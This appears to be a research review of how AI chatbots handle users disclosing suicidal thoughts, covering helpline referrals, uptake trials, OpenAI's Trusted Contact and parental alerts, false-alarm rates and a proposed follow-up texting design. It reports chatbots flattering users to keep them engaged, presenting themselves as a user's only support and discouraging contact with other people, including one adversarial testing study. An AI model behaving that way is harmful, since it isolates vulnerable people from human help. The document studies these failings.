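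The severity of the user's first message had little effect on how long chatbots kept recommending help. They continued through about one more refusal if the user had said they intended to act than if the user had only wished to be dead. Severity mattered more after the subject changed, when the odds of another referral were ten times as high for users who had expressed intent as for those who had only wished to be dead.

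The users were refusing help, but only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged them to seek it asked what stood in the way. A person who knows the phone number and has just refused to call it probably gains little from seeing it again. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and extra safety layers that companies may add to their apps, so the versions people use could behave differently.

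### How many people act on a referral?

There is little evidence on how many people act on a referral, and most of it does not come from chatbots. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people were already on a helpline's website, so chatbot users who get an unexpected phone number may be even less likely to use it.

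If one user in ten called and the call halved their risk, the referral would reduce the whole group's risk by only 5%. Getting more people to call could therefore matter as much as improving the call.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the best-known attempt to raise the share of people who act on a referral. The trial took place on Koko, a mental health app whose users support one another. Software picked out users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app offered them crisis services. For a randomly chosen group, the app also asked what might stop them from using these services and replied with a short automated message about the reason they gave. Several hours later, it asked users whether they had contacted a service.

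Among those who answered, people who had received the extra message were 23% more likely to say they had contacted a crisis service. This was a relative increase, so if 30% of the comparison group had made contact, 37% of the group that got the message would have. That is encouraging for a few lines of automated text. However, only about 41% of participants answered, and nobody checked their answers with the crisis services. As in the Tehran postcard trial, some people may have given the answer they thought was wanted. Insel suspects that far fewer people called than said they would.

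The Dutch helpline tried a similar message and recorded clicks rather than relying on self-reports. Van der Burgt and colleagues randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to contact the helpline. Half were assigned a message that addressed their main reason for not making contact, and the other half general written advice. The most common reason was that they did not think their problems were serious enough.

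Of the people who completed the trial, 33.1% clicked the helpline link after the tailored message and 35.7% after the general text. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the tailored message helped. More people dropped out of the tailored-message group. If none of the dropouts clicked, the figures for everyone randomised would be 20% and 24%.

People who got the tailored message nevertheless said they were more likely to contact the helpline later. The message therefore seemed to improve stated intentions but not recorded behaviour. This makes the Koko result less convincing, because it also relied on what people said. But the trials differed in other ways. Koko's users had come to talk to peers, while the Dutch participants were already on a helpline's website.

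About a third of the people who completed the Dutch trial clicked the link, whichever text they saw, whereas fewer than a tenth of people who take the self-test normally visit the contact page. A direct link at the right moment may matter more than a clever argument. This comparison was not randomised and leaves out the dropouts, so it is only a reason to test the idea. People who click may also never talk to anyone, because they can still close the window or find that nobody answers.

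Social media platforms have shown crisis numbers automatically for years, yet Cohen, Dobias and colleagues note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research has examined whether young people use them. No chatbot company appears to have published how many users see a helpline number, how many call it and how many get through. The evaluation of the reThink chatbot traced users from a warning on Pornhub to a helpline, and it is more informative about these steps than anything available for ChatGPT or its competitors.

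The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues provides indirect evidence. Nearly nine in ten participants said an AI chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, but how often it did so was not detectably related to whether they had contacted a professional after talking to the AI (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86). By contrast, people whose chatbot had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49).

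The interval for professional referrals is wide enough to include a substantial benefit, so the finding doesn't establish that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines. A chatbot is also more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one, and participants had to remember up to a year of conversations. The finding is a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns which suggestion people get. Users in such a trial would decide for themselves whether to contact the friend, whereas with Trusted Contact, OpenAI alerts the contact directly.

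### What users say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts and some wish to act on them. Participants most favoured acknowledging what the person had said and then showing standard crisis resources. Opinion was sharply divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. If participants had ranked the replies at random, about 17% would have put it first and about 17% last.

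The researchers then scored each person by comparing how highly they ranked the three replies that offered resources or a human with how highly they ranked the three that continued the conversation. Scores can range from −3, for someone who ranked all three conversational replies above the others, to +3, for someone who ranked all three below.

| Participants | Average preference for resources or a human |
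|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| At least two markers of high risk | +0.07 |

The preference was weakest in the highest-risk group, the people a handoff is meant for. But their average score was close to zero, so as a group they were undecided rather than opposed. The score also combines an immediate connection to a human with milder options such as showing a phone number, so it does not show how this group felt about each one. The result therefore does not establish that people in danger reject warm transfers.

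People's reasons for turning to AI partly explain their reluctance. The most common reason, which 62% gave, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person. About 28% thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help, which was also the most common barrier in the Dutch trial. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. This fear is sometimes reasonable, because some helplines have sent police to callers without their consent.

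These answers were about an imaginary conversation, and people may want something different in a real crisis. Someone might also dislike being connected to a counsellor and still be safer for it, or welcome a long conversation with a chatbot that doesn't help them. But few people will probably accept a handoff they dislike, and some may learn to hide their suicidal thoughts from the chatbot to avoid it.

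### When a referral feels like a dismissal

Some people object to referrals because a person who has finally managed to say that they want to die may take a phone number as a sign that the listener wants to be rid of them. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent went to sleep without calling.

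None of the study's 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after the conversation they described, including those whose chatbot had repeatedly told them to. However, only four had turned to AI while actively suicidal. Many of the others were upset by a quarrel, a bereavement or a worsening of long-standing problems, and may not have needed a crisis line. The study does not report how many respondents had received a helpline number. Even if all 53 had, the absence of any reported contact would be consistent with a true contact rate of up to about 7%.

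The respondents were also self-selected. They saw the survey on the website or in the newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and chose to spend about 45 minutes describing one memorable crisis in exchange for a $50 gift card. Nearly four in five were satisfied with how the AI had responded. People who closed the chatbot, called 988 and forgot about the AI would have had less reason to take part, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

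Accounts like these can establish that a referral sometimes makes a person feel worse, and can reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, but they can't show how common the reaction is or whether the person would have been safer without the referral. The same limits apply to the study's positive findings. After talking to the AI, 60% of respondents did something constructive, such as using a coping technique (22%), seeking professional care (20%) or talking to a friend or relative (18%), but some of them would probably have done so anyway.

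A chatbot may also seem dismissive because it stops inviting the user to talk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The model, OLMo-2-32b, nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. Invitations became rarer as the disclosures added up, and by the seventh message they were about a sixth as likely as at the start. Judd and colleagues worry that a person at risk would experience this as abandonment.

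We don't know whether a real user would feel abandoned, because therapists wrote and rated the conversations. The pattern may also be out of date. When the simulated user in Nepal and colleagues' study refused help, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies.

Continuing the conversation also has risks. The chatbots that stopped referring the user to human help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. It replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but did not mention outside help again in that reply. The reply may be comforting, but it could also confirm a lonely person's belief that they can talk only to the chatbot.

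In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of participants said that a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, the figure was 67%. How often people used AI for emotional support was not related to how many of these harmful chatbot behaviours they reported. People whose chatbot had more often encouraged them to keep talking also relied on AI more. These results do not show that longer conversations cause harm, because the most distressed people may both talk to chatbots and judge their replies differently.

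Rein and colleagues had testers try to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail in 20 long conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 of the conversations had at least one serious fault. Most often, the model flattered or agreed with the user to keep them engaged. Because the testers were looking for failures, the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

A chatbot can refer someone to human help and still listen to them. It could acknowledge what the person has said, offer a human contact, ask what makes reaching out difficult, and keep talking while the person decides. The mental health experts interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* suggested small steps of this kind, such as helping the user think of someone supportive or practise what to say. The Koko and Dutch trials tested only a single automated reply to one stated barrier, so they are weak evidence about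 a conversation that adapts to the person.

Some barriers are practical, and persuasion alone won't remove them. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would look after him if she were hospitalized. Giving her a crisis line number wouldn't solve that problem, but a chatbot that asked why she wouldn't call could help her work out who might stay with him.

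## Alerts from AI systems to reviewers, relatives and staff

Some AI systems contact a human themselves instead of waiting for the user to do it, because someone who would never call a helpline may still answer when a friend rings. The human may be a reviewer at the company, a relative, or a member of staff who is already following the conversation. The user then doesn't have to make the first contact, which is the step at which many referrals seem to fail. But an alert can frighten families needlessly, and it reveals something the user may have told nobody else.

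### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact to adults with personal ChatGPT accounts in May 2026. The company's announcement and its help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. The user names one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. The feature stays off unless they do, and either of them can end the arrangement later.
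2. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of suicide.
3. If the systems find such signs, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

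Users agree to all this in advance, probably when they are calmer than they would be in a crisis. OpenAI also promises that nobody will review a conversation for this purpose unless ChatGPT has first told the user.

The notice in the third step may help by itself, since a user who expects OpenAI to contact a friend has a reason to speak to the friend first. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues weakly supports nudging people towards friends in this way.

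Much then depends on what the contact does. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to start with a calm check-in, ask directly about suicide, offer to call a crisis line together and agree on when to talk again. It says that contacts who can't reach the person should try another way or ask someone else to check on them, and that they should call the emergency services if they think the person is in immediate danger. An alert can therefore still lead to a police visit, even though OpenAI did not request one.

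The short message protects the user's privacy but makes the contact's job harder. Unlike a counsellor who takes a warm transfer, a trusted contact can't tell whether the user mentioned a passing thought of suicide or a plan to act that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Most friends lack that training, but they can do things a counsellor can't, such as staying the night.

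### Who will have named a contact?

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone only if the user has named them. OpenAI said in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that the feature had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. Neither the reporter nor her editor had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague who opened a new account heard nothing about it during sign-up. When she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts.

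That is a bad time to ask, because the user has to choose a person, send an invitation and wait for an answer, which could take days. Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

The people who most need Trusted Contact may not enrol. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could overcome this. Sophie Rottenberg, who died before the feature existed, had told ChatGPT to keep everything private, so it seems unlikely that she would have named a contact. But in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people in peer support for suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They had already told others about their suicidal thoughts, so Trusted Contact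 may suit them better than it suits people who have told nobody.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents earlier, in September 2025, as part of its parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and receive notifications when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. According to The Decoder, the system at launch could also alert emergency services if necessary, and it would notify parents if the link was removed. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added alerts about eating disorders. It has committed to notifying parents within an hour.

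In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, published tests in which these alerts mostly failed to arrive. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that explicit conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes writing about cutting herself. Another, during a half-hour conversation, wrote that she needed to make a plan "to end it". Some conversations lasted an hour. The institute did receive four alerts in its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

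OpenAI replied that it checks parents' identities before linking accounts, which can take several hours, and that most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. The checks are reasonable because an alert to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which could still fall within "several hours". But Fowler writes that the testers also saw failures well beyond that window, so OpenAI's explanation probably accounts for only some of the missing alerts.

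The system sent two alerts for 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but the bar for messaging a parent is higher, and one alert can cover many prompts from the same teenager. The figure therefore does not mean that the system missed 99% of emergencies. The lack of alerts on new accounts is more worrying. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Waiting for repeated signs would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who opens up for the first time.

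If no alert goes out, it becomes more important for the AI system to direct the user to help. Before the teen mode launched, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to the prompts that warranted a crisis resource. Afterwards, it did so in 23%, though it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

OpenAI appears to have published no figures on how many alerts it has sent to parents or trusted contacts, how many were mistaken, or what happened afterwards. It does measure how users respond to break reminders. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared.

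### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Take a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those at risk and has a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else.

1. There are 1,500 users at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It misses 150.
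2. The other 998,500 users are not at risk. The detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985 people.
3. It flags 11,335 people altogether, of whom 1,350, or 12%, really are at risk. This is the positive predictive value.

With a specificity of 99.9%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and the positive predictive value would be 57%.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms before anyone else hears about them. As an invented example, suppose they dismiss 90% of the false alarms but also mistakenly dismiss 10% of the real cases, and each review takes five minutes.

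| Per million users in a week | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |
| Hours of review | 945 | 196 |
| At-risk users whose contact gets an alert | 1,215 | 1,215 |
| False alerts to contacts | 999 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value after review | 55% | 92% |

With the weaker detector, most alerts are wrong, and human review raises the share that are right to slightly more than half. Review takes about 24 full-time reviewers per million users and adds a delay. The reviewers also dismiss 135 people who are at risk, and strangers read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never at risk. Reviewers would probably do worse in practice, because they work from the same text as the software and may make the same mistakes.

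Even with the better detector, covering 900 million users would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few users have a trusted contact or its detector flags far fewer people than in this example, which might mean it misses more of those at risk.

The specificity also has to be high per user, not just per conversation. If people have ten separate conversations a week and the software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand (a specificity of 99.9%), it will flag about 1% of harmless users every week, a weekly specificity of only about 99% per user.

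An alarm in this example counts as true if the person has expressed suicidal planning or intent. Most such people would not attempt suicide in the following week. If "at risk" meant that someone would make an attempt without intervention, the positive predictive value would be much lower, as it was for the VA's REACH VET model.

### Moderators who are already in the conversation

Supportiv, an American company, avoids some of this delay by having a person present from the start. It runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, with a trained moderator. When software flags a message that suggests suicidal thoughts, the moderator asks, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" Users who say yes, or who can't commit to staying safe for 24 hours, leave the group and see a page of crisis services.

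*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analysed 169,181 of these chats from 2024. All its authors were current or former employees of Supportiv. The software flagged 87.5% of the chats in which moderators found suicidal thoughts, and had a specificity of 90.5%. About 54% of its flags were false alarms (a positive predictive value of 46%).

That is much better than the 12% in the example, even though the specificity is lower, because suicidal thoughts were far more common on Supportiv. The study reports them in 3.19% of chats, but that figure is the number of cases divided by the number of visits, and several people visit each chat. The actual share of chats was about 8.5%. If the same software monitored a million users of whom 0.15% were at risk, it would produce about 95,000 false alarms, and only 1.4% of its flags would be correct. A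 detector that works well in a service for distressed people can therefore be almost useless in a general chatbot.

The accuracy figures are probably also too favourable. The study measured accuracy against the moderator's judgement, but in about four-fifths of cases the software had flagged the chat before the moderator asked about suicide, so the flag could have prompted the question that confirmed it. If both the software and the moderator missed someone, the study counted that chat as correctly ignored. A language model checked the classifications afterwards, but the moderators' judgement remained final.

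Speed is a clearer advantage. When users were actively suicidal, moderators began asking about it an average of 71 seconds after the flag. The page of crisis services followed about four minutes after the moderator's last question, because moderators and other users often kept talking to the person. An hour's wait for a review is long by comparison, since a crisis can grow or pass in that time.

Moderators referred users in this way 5,472 times, but the referrals only directed users to a service that they had to call or text themselves, and users lost contact with the moderator and the group. Nobody recorded whether they made contact, and the service collects no names that would allow a follow-up. The researchers report that feelings such as despair and loneliness eased during the chats, but they left actively suicidal users out of this analysis. The evidence for everyone else is also weak,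 because a language model scored people's messages, the analysis included only chats that began with strong negative emotion, and there was no comparison group without a chat. The study therefore supports the claim that software can help a moderator notice risk quickly, but it can't show that the referrals reduced harm.

Staff also monitored conversations in the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The trial, published in 2025, randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and gave 106 of them access to the chatbot. Staff stepped in 28 times: 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal at the start, so an ordinary service might need to intervene more often. The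 trial did not randomise who received these interventions, so it can't show what they achieved.

### Monitoring software in schools

American schools began using automated alerts before chatbot companies did. Programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan pupils' writing and searches on school accounts and devices, usually with no way for pupils to opt out, and warn staff about possible self-harm or violence.

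In 2025 the Associated Press examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged that almost two-thirds were not a problem. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. Gaggle's staff screen what the software finds before they warn a school, so the false alarms had passed a human review. But officials thought more than 400 incidents deserved attention, and some of the pupils involved may have got help they would otherwise have missed.

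A false alarm does little harm if a counsellor speaks privately to the pupil, but much more if the police respond. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers had woken a family at night because software had flagged a poem their 17-year-old daughter had written years earlier. The Associated Press found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. Some of these pupils may have been in great danger. However, forced hospitalisation appeared to harm patients whose cases were borderline in Allegheny County, so the number of hospitalisations does not measure success.

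Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed this software in 2023 and found very little evidence about its benefits or risks. Counsellors can describe pupils they believe an alert saved, and parents can describe alerts that frightened their children, but these accounts don't show whether fewer pupils harm themselves in schools that use the software.

### Will people stop disclosing?

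The main privacy objection is that alerts could discourage the disclosures they depend on. Many people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they believe nobody else will find out. If they learn that a relative might, they may keep quiet, use vaguer words or move to another chatbot. They would then lose the referral and any chance to talk, and nobody would be alerted.

There is some indirect evidence that alerts could make suicidal people less open with a chatbot. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, fear of telling a professional was one of the reasons for turning to AI. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, about six in ten pupils whose schools monitored them agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. Neither survey measured the effect of alerts on what suicidal people tell a chatbot.

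OpenAI replies that adults choose whether to take part and whom to name, that a trained person reviews every alert before it is sent, and that the contact never sees the conversation. This is a good answer for adults who enrol, since they can use ChatGPT without accepting alerts. It is weaker for teenagers, because the alert goes to a parent whom they may not have chosen to confide in and who may be part of the problem. Limiting what the alert contains helps only partly, because the person may have wanted to hide that they had talked about suicide at all.

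Even a small drop in disclosure could cancel the benefit of alerts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 at-risk users who would tell a chatbot about their risk if there were no alerts, 5% would attempt suicide. With alerts, 800 still disclose and their risk falls to 4.5%, but the other 200 stop disclosing and their risk rises to 7% because they face the crisis alone. There would be four fewer attempts among the 800 and four more among the 200. Nobody has measured how many users stop disclosing because of alerts or how that affects them.

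## What the trials imply for designing an AI escalation

No trial seems to have tested whether an AI escalation reduces self-harm, so designers of an escalation have to rely on trials of letters, texts and calls. How well those results apply depends on how closely chatbot users, and the messages they would get, resemble the participants and messages in the trials.

### How far do the trials carry over?

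Law, Rogers and colleagues (2026) note in *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* that earlier trials of caring contacts recruited mainly people in crisis or mental health care. A chatbot has to infer a crisis from what a user types, and many of the people it flags will be in little danger. This should reduce the absolute effect of contact, and the evidence for that is good, because contact can't prevent an attempt by someone who wouldn't have made one.

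Nobody knows whether the proportional effect would shrink too. The outreach trial among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts found no benefit, which is discouraging. Wright and colleagues argue that because caring messages don't mention suicide, there is no reason they should help only suicidal people. Their trial among stressed veterans will test this. *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* (Ng, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on people who have suicidal thoughts but have not acted on them.

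A hospital also knows its patient's name, address and history, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address. The company can't write to some of the people it flags, and it can't tell who has attempted suicide before, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as one of the most reliable signs of future risk. *Adapting Caring Contacts for Veterans* (Landes, Jegley and colleagues, 2021) reports that even at a VA emergency department, 49 of the 532 veterans who screened positive for suicide risk had no postal address. Anonymity should therefore weaken the effect across everyone flagged. Its effect on a person who does get the message is a matter of judgement. Someone who has confided only in a chatbot may have nobody else who writes to them, but a message from a stranger who knows about a private conversation could also alarm them.

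Replacing a human sender with an automated one should also weaken the effect. Experiments support this, but they measured how people value a message, not whether they harm themselves. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because many of the human messages in the trials were templates. Sydney's openly automated texts seemed to do some good, while the veterans' letters, signed by real people they did not know, did not detectably reduce attempts. The recipient's belief that a particular person had them in mind may matter more than whether a human sent the message.

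A referral is usually a single message, while the best-supported programmes sent messages for a year or more. That difference should also weaken the effect, though the evidence is indirect. Pooled results look better for repeated contacts than for single ones, but no trial seems to have randomly assigned people to receive one message or several.

Timing is the one difference that could favour the chatbot. In Sydney, the first text arrived a month after discharge, whereas a chatbot can respond within seconds, when an impulse to die may be at its strongest. This is a judgement, because caring contacts are not meant for emergencies and their trials provide little evidence on whether a faster response helps. Wright and colleagues remind participants that staff read messages only in business hours and can't provide crisis services. Someone who is about to act on the impulse needs a live conversation,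 and the evidence on those comes mainly from crisis lines.

Four of the five differences point to a smaller effect, so a designer should treat the 15% reduction in odds suggested by the pooled trials as optimistic. An escalation should both connect the user to someone during the crisis and follow up once it has eased, and the trials are a much better guide to the follow-up.

### Eight design choices

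| Design choice | Best support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up more than once | Trials | Nobody has compared one message with several |
| Do not substitute untested self-help content for human contact | One trial | The rise in self-harm could be due to chance |
| Ask for nothing | Weaker studies | All caring contacts do this, so their trials can't show what it adds |
| Let the user reply | Weaker studies | The trial that compares texts with and without replies has no public results |
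| Connect the user instead of only naming a number | Weaker studies | The studies measured use of services, not harm |
| Reserve intrusive steps for clear danger | Weaker studies | The best evidence concerns hospital stays in one county |
| Keep the conversation open after a referral | Reasoning alone | The chatbot could become a substitute for people |
| Obtain consent in advance | Reasoning alone | The people at highest risk may not enrol |

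Caring contacts ask for nothing in the sense that they do not ask people to use services or to look after themselves, as *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* explains. They can still mention help. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* is the protocol of a trial in which a health insurer's records of release from jail prompt the messages. Each message expresses care, makes no demands and includes a reminder of where to find support. The seven recipients whom Ng and colleagues interviewed liked not having to reply. But the safety plans in the American jail trial suggest that contact that asks something of people may also work.

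Letting people reply takes staff time, and Sydney's texts may have worked without replies. The reason to allow them is that a few people will use them to ask for help, as some of Motto's patients did. If nobody will read the replies, the message should make that clear, because a person in danger who writes back and hears nothing could be worse off than one who never got a text.

Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression or anxiety. Patients who received a warm handoff, meaning staff introduced them in person, were significantly more likely to engage with mental health services at the same clinic than those referred electronically. This was a correlation, and staff may have chosen the more willing patients for in-person introductions. A chatbot's warm transfer also depends on someone answering, and people who text 988 have sometimes waited more than 12 minutes.

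That wait is the clearest reason to keep the conversation open. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in a crisis effectively abandons them and may itself be harmful. The chatbot can stay with the user until a counsellor answers, without presenting itself as an alternative to the counsellor.

Asking for consent in advance will reduce the number of people the programme reaches. Reger and colleagues enrolled veterans automatically, and only 70 of about 94,000 opted out. In Newcastle, where the researchers asked for consent, a fifth refused the postcards. The reasons to ask first are therefore privacy and trust. A veteran who rings a crisis line has asked an organisation for help, whereas a chatbot user may believe that no human will ever know what they said. Unexpected messages could also discourage disclosure, as alerts might.

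The outreach trial's result for online skills training is a reason not to send people a course instead of referring them to a person, though it doesn't justify banning every breathing exercise from a chatbot's replies.

### A worked design: texts from a named person

This design covers the follow-up. It assumes that the chatbot has already offered, during the conversation, to connect the user to a crisis counsellor.

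At sign-up, every adult user can agree to let a member of a follow-up team text them if a conversation suggests they are at risk. Users who have not decided get the same offer after a flagged conversation. The trigger is a statement of recent self-harm, or of current suicidal thoughts with some wish or plan to act, and a trained reviewer must confirm it. The threshold can be lower than for an alert to a relative, because a discreet text sent by mistake reveals nothing to the user's family. The reviewer should leave out anyone a message might frighten, as Landes and colleagues did with eight veterans for reasons such as paranoia. If the system flags the user again during the year, the chatbot offers live help again, but the series of texts does not restart.

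The sender should be one real person who signs with a first name. If the user has already talked to a counsellor through a transfer, that counsellor is the best choice, because the messages will then come from someone the user knows, as in Motto's trial. A crisis line could also run the series itself. The SPRING trial sends its texts in partnership with a state hotline, according to AFSP's *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care*. A named stranger may still be better than an anonymous team. In Landes and colleagues' programme, the nurse manager signed every card, regardless of who had treated the patient, and seven of the eight veterans surveyed felt some connection to her. These eight had volunteered for an interview, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

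The first text goes out the next day. It might read:

> Hi Sam, it's Maya from the follow-up team you signed up for. I'm a real person, and I wanted to ask how things are after yesterday. You don't have to answer, but if you do, I'll write back on the next weekday. You can call or text 988 at any hour to talk to someone. If you'd like me to stop texting, you can reply STOP.

The wording doesn't mention suicide or the chatbot because other people may see the phone. It also draws on *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* (Ng, Diamond and Ang, 2024), in which 17 peer support workers in Auckland reviewed draft texts for people who had recently attempted suicide. The workers wanted recipients to know who was writing, how often texts would come, what would happen if they replied and how to stop the texts. One thought it sounded "a little too happy" to hope someone's day was going well so soon after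 an attempt. The workers also liked the idea of a phone call before the first text, to show that a real person was behind it. A call demands more of users than a text, so they should be able to choose whether to get one when they enrol.

Ten more texts follow, after one and two weeks and then after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months. The monthly schedule is modeled on the Newcastle postcards and the veterans' letters, and the early texts cover the weeks when risk is probably highest. Nobody knows how many texts are best. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes a trial with 28 to 30 texts in a year, including one on each of the first three days. Maya should vary the day and hour, as Wright and colleagues do, so that the texts don't look automated. She should not attach mood questionnaires, because some already distressed participants in the pilot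 by Law and colleagues said that frequent questions about their state of mind made them feel worse.

Replies need a plan before the first text goes out:

- Maya answers an ordinary reply by the next working day, in her own words.
- If a reply shows distress, she responds with support and offers to connect the user to a crisis line.
- If the user describes a plan or has a lethal weapon, and refuses to talk to a crisis line, she consults a clinician immediately. They send emergency services only if nothing less intrusive will keep the person safe.
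- Outside working hours, software checks replies for signs of danger and offers an immediate connection to a crisis line. This message states that it is automatic.

The first three steps resemble Wright and colleagues' protocol. The last step is based only on reasoning, but without it a user could write on Friday night that they were about to act and get no answer until Monday.

The texts stop when the user asks, when the number turns out to belong to someone else, or after a year. Users can also pause them. The texts continue if the user doesn't reply, because they are meant for people who don't. The final text should make clear that it is the last and repeat where to find help, as the last card in the VA programme did. Few people are likely to object. Two of the 30 participants in the pilot by Law and colleagues declined further messages, and none of the veterans in the emergency department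 programme asked for the cards to stop.

The staffing load depends on how many people reply and how many of them are in danger. These figures are invented, except for the number of texts.

| Task, per person enrolled for a year | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged conversations | Two reviews of 5 minutes for each person enrolled | 10 |
| Choosing and adapting texts | 11 texts at 2 minutes each | 22 |
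| Answering ordinary replies | 2 replies at 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Responding to a crisis | 60 minutes for one person in ten | 6 |
| Total | | 48 |

At 48 minutes each, 1,000 people would take 800 hours, or about half of one full-time post. The true time may be higher. The VA programme set aside half of a clerk's time to send cards to 475 people, or roughly two hours per person, although printed cards take longer to send than texts. Wright and colleagues expect that one person could text "hundreds" of people at once, which also suggests that two hours per person is more realistic.

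If the series lowered the odds of an attempt by 15%, it would prevent one attempt for about every 93 people with a yearly risk of 7.7%, the rate among the veterans sent letters. That would take 75 to 190 hours of staff time. If the yearly risk were 1%, the series would have to go to about 670 people to prevent one attempt, which would take 540 to 1,340 hours.

The senders may not need to be clinicians. Wright and colleagues report that community members without clinical training can deliver caring messages in a way that recipients accept. However, the evidence they cite is their trial in Native communities, which found no substantial benefit.

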